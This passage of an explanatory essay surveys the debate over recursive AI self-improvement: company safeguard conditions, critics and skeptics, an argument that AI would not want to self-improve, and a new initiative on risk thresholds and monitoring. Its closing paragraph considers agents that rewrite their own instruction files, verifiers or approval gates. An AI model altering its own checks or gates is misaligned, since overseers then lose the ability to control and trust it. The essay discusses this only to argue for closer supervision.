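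The doubt about feasibility is harder to answer. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones, provided, among other conditions, that OpenAI's protections remain stronger than the rival's. A company acting alone has less reason to hold back when others do not. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes research on verification, including a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. If that research succeeded, it would help with Anthropic's second condition but do little for the first.

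Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, calls the pursuit of fully autonomous improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). He worries mainly about speed, because AI works much faster than people and the process would accelerate as AI took over more of the research. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development by September, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised.

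ABC News presents the view of John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, as more grounded. He says that researchers have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next, and that past attempts to have models improve AI systems brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) likewise cites critics who see coding being automated but no sign of impending doom. AISI acknowledges that progress could slow down as well as speed up. In Epoch AI's test, agents fell far short of a training technique that people had invented. This result supports the more cautious forecasts, but AI's share of research is rising quickly enough that such results may not hold for long.

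Other people expect benefits and fear that heavy rules would block them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI system capable of improving itself would have good reason not to, because an improved version might have different goals and threaten the original, just as very capable AI might threaten people. Guarding against an unlikely danger could hold back useful work, including work on safety, and draw attention away from greater risks. The argument applies best to a system that has stable goals and decides whether to change. It offers little reassurance about an agent whose training loop updates it automatically, as Absolute Zero's does, because that agent cannot refuse the update.

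The companies also disagree with one another. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's models. OpenAI plans an automated AI researcher by March 2028, yet ABC News quotes the company as saying that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists finding ways to keep people in the loop among its main goals.

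Part of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. ABC News notes that some companies apply the term to any AI contribution to better models, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Thickstun is describing the broader sense and Aguirre the narrower one, so both could be right. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, is trying to draw a more useful distinction. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

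Her institute began this work in August 2026 in partnership with Aguirre's organisation, supported by an $875,000 grant, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Partnering with a leading critic may make some developers wary, although the project also plans to work with developers and government safety bodies. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on what oversight should look like. The project aims to set risk thresholds and develop monitoring for systems that can modify their own behaviour.

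That last phrase is broad enough to cover an agent that rewrites its own instruction file every night, which the company thresholds leave out. A threshold based on an agent's configuration could distinguish cases that a threshold based on research speed treats alike. An agent that picks refund exercises from an approved list, with a fixed verifier and a gate it cannot alter, is close to routine development. The same agent would need much closer supervision if it could also write its own verifiers or change the gate, even if it never did any AI research.
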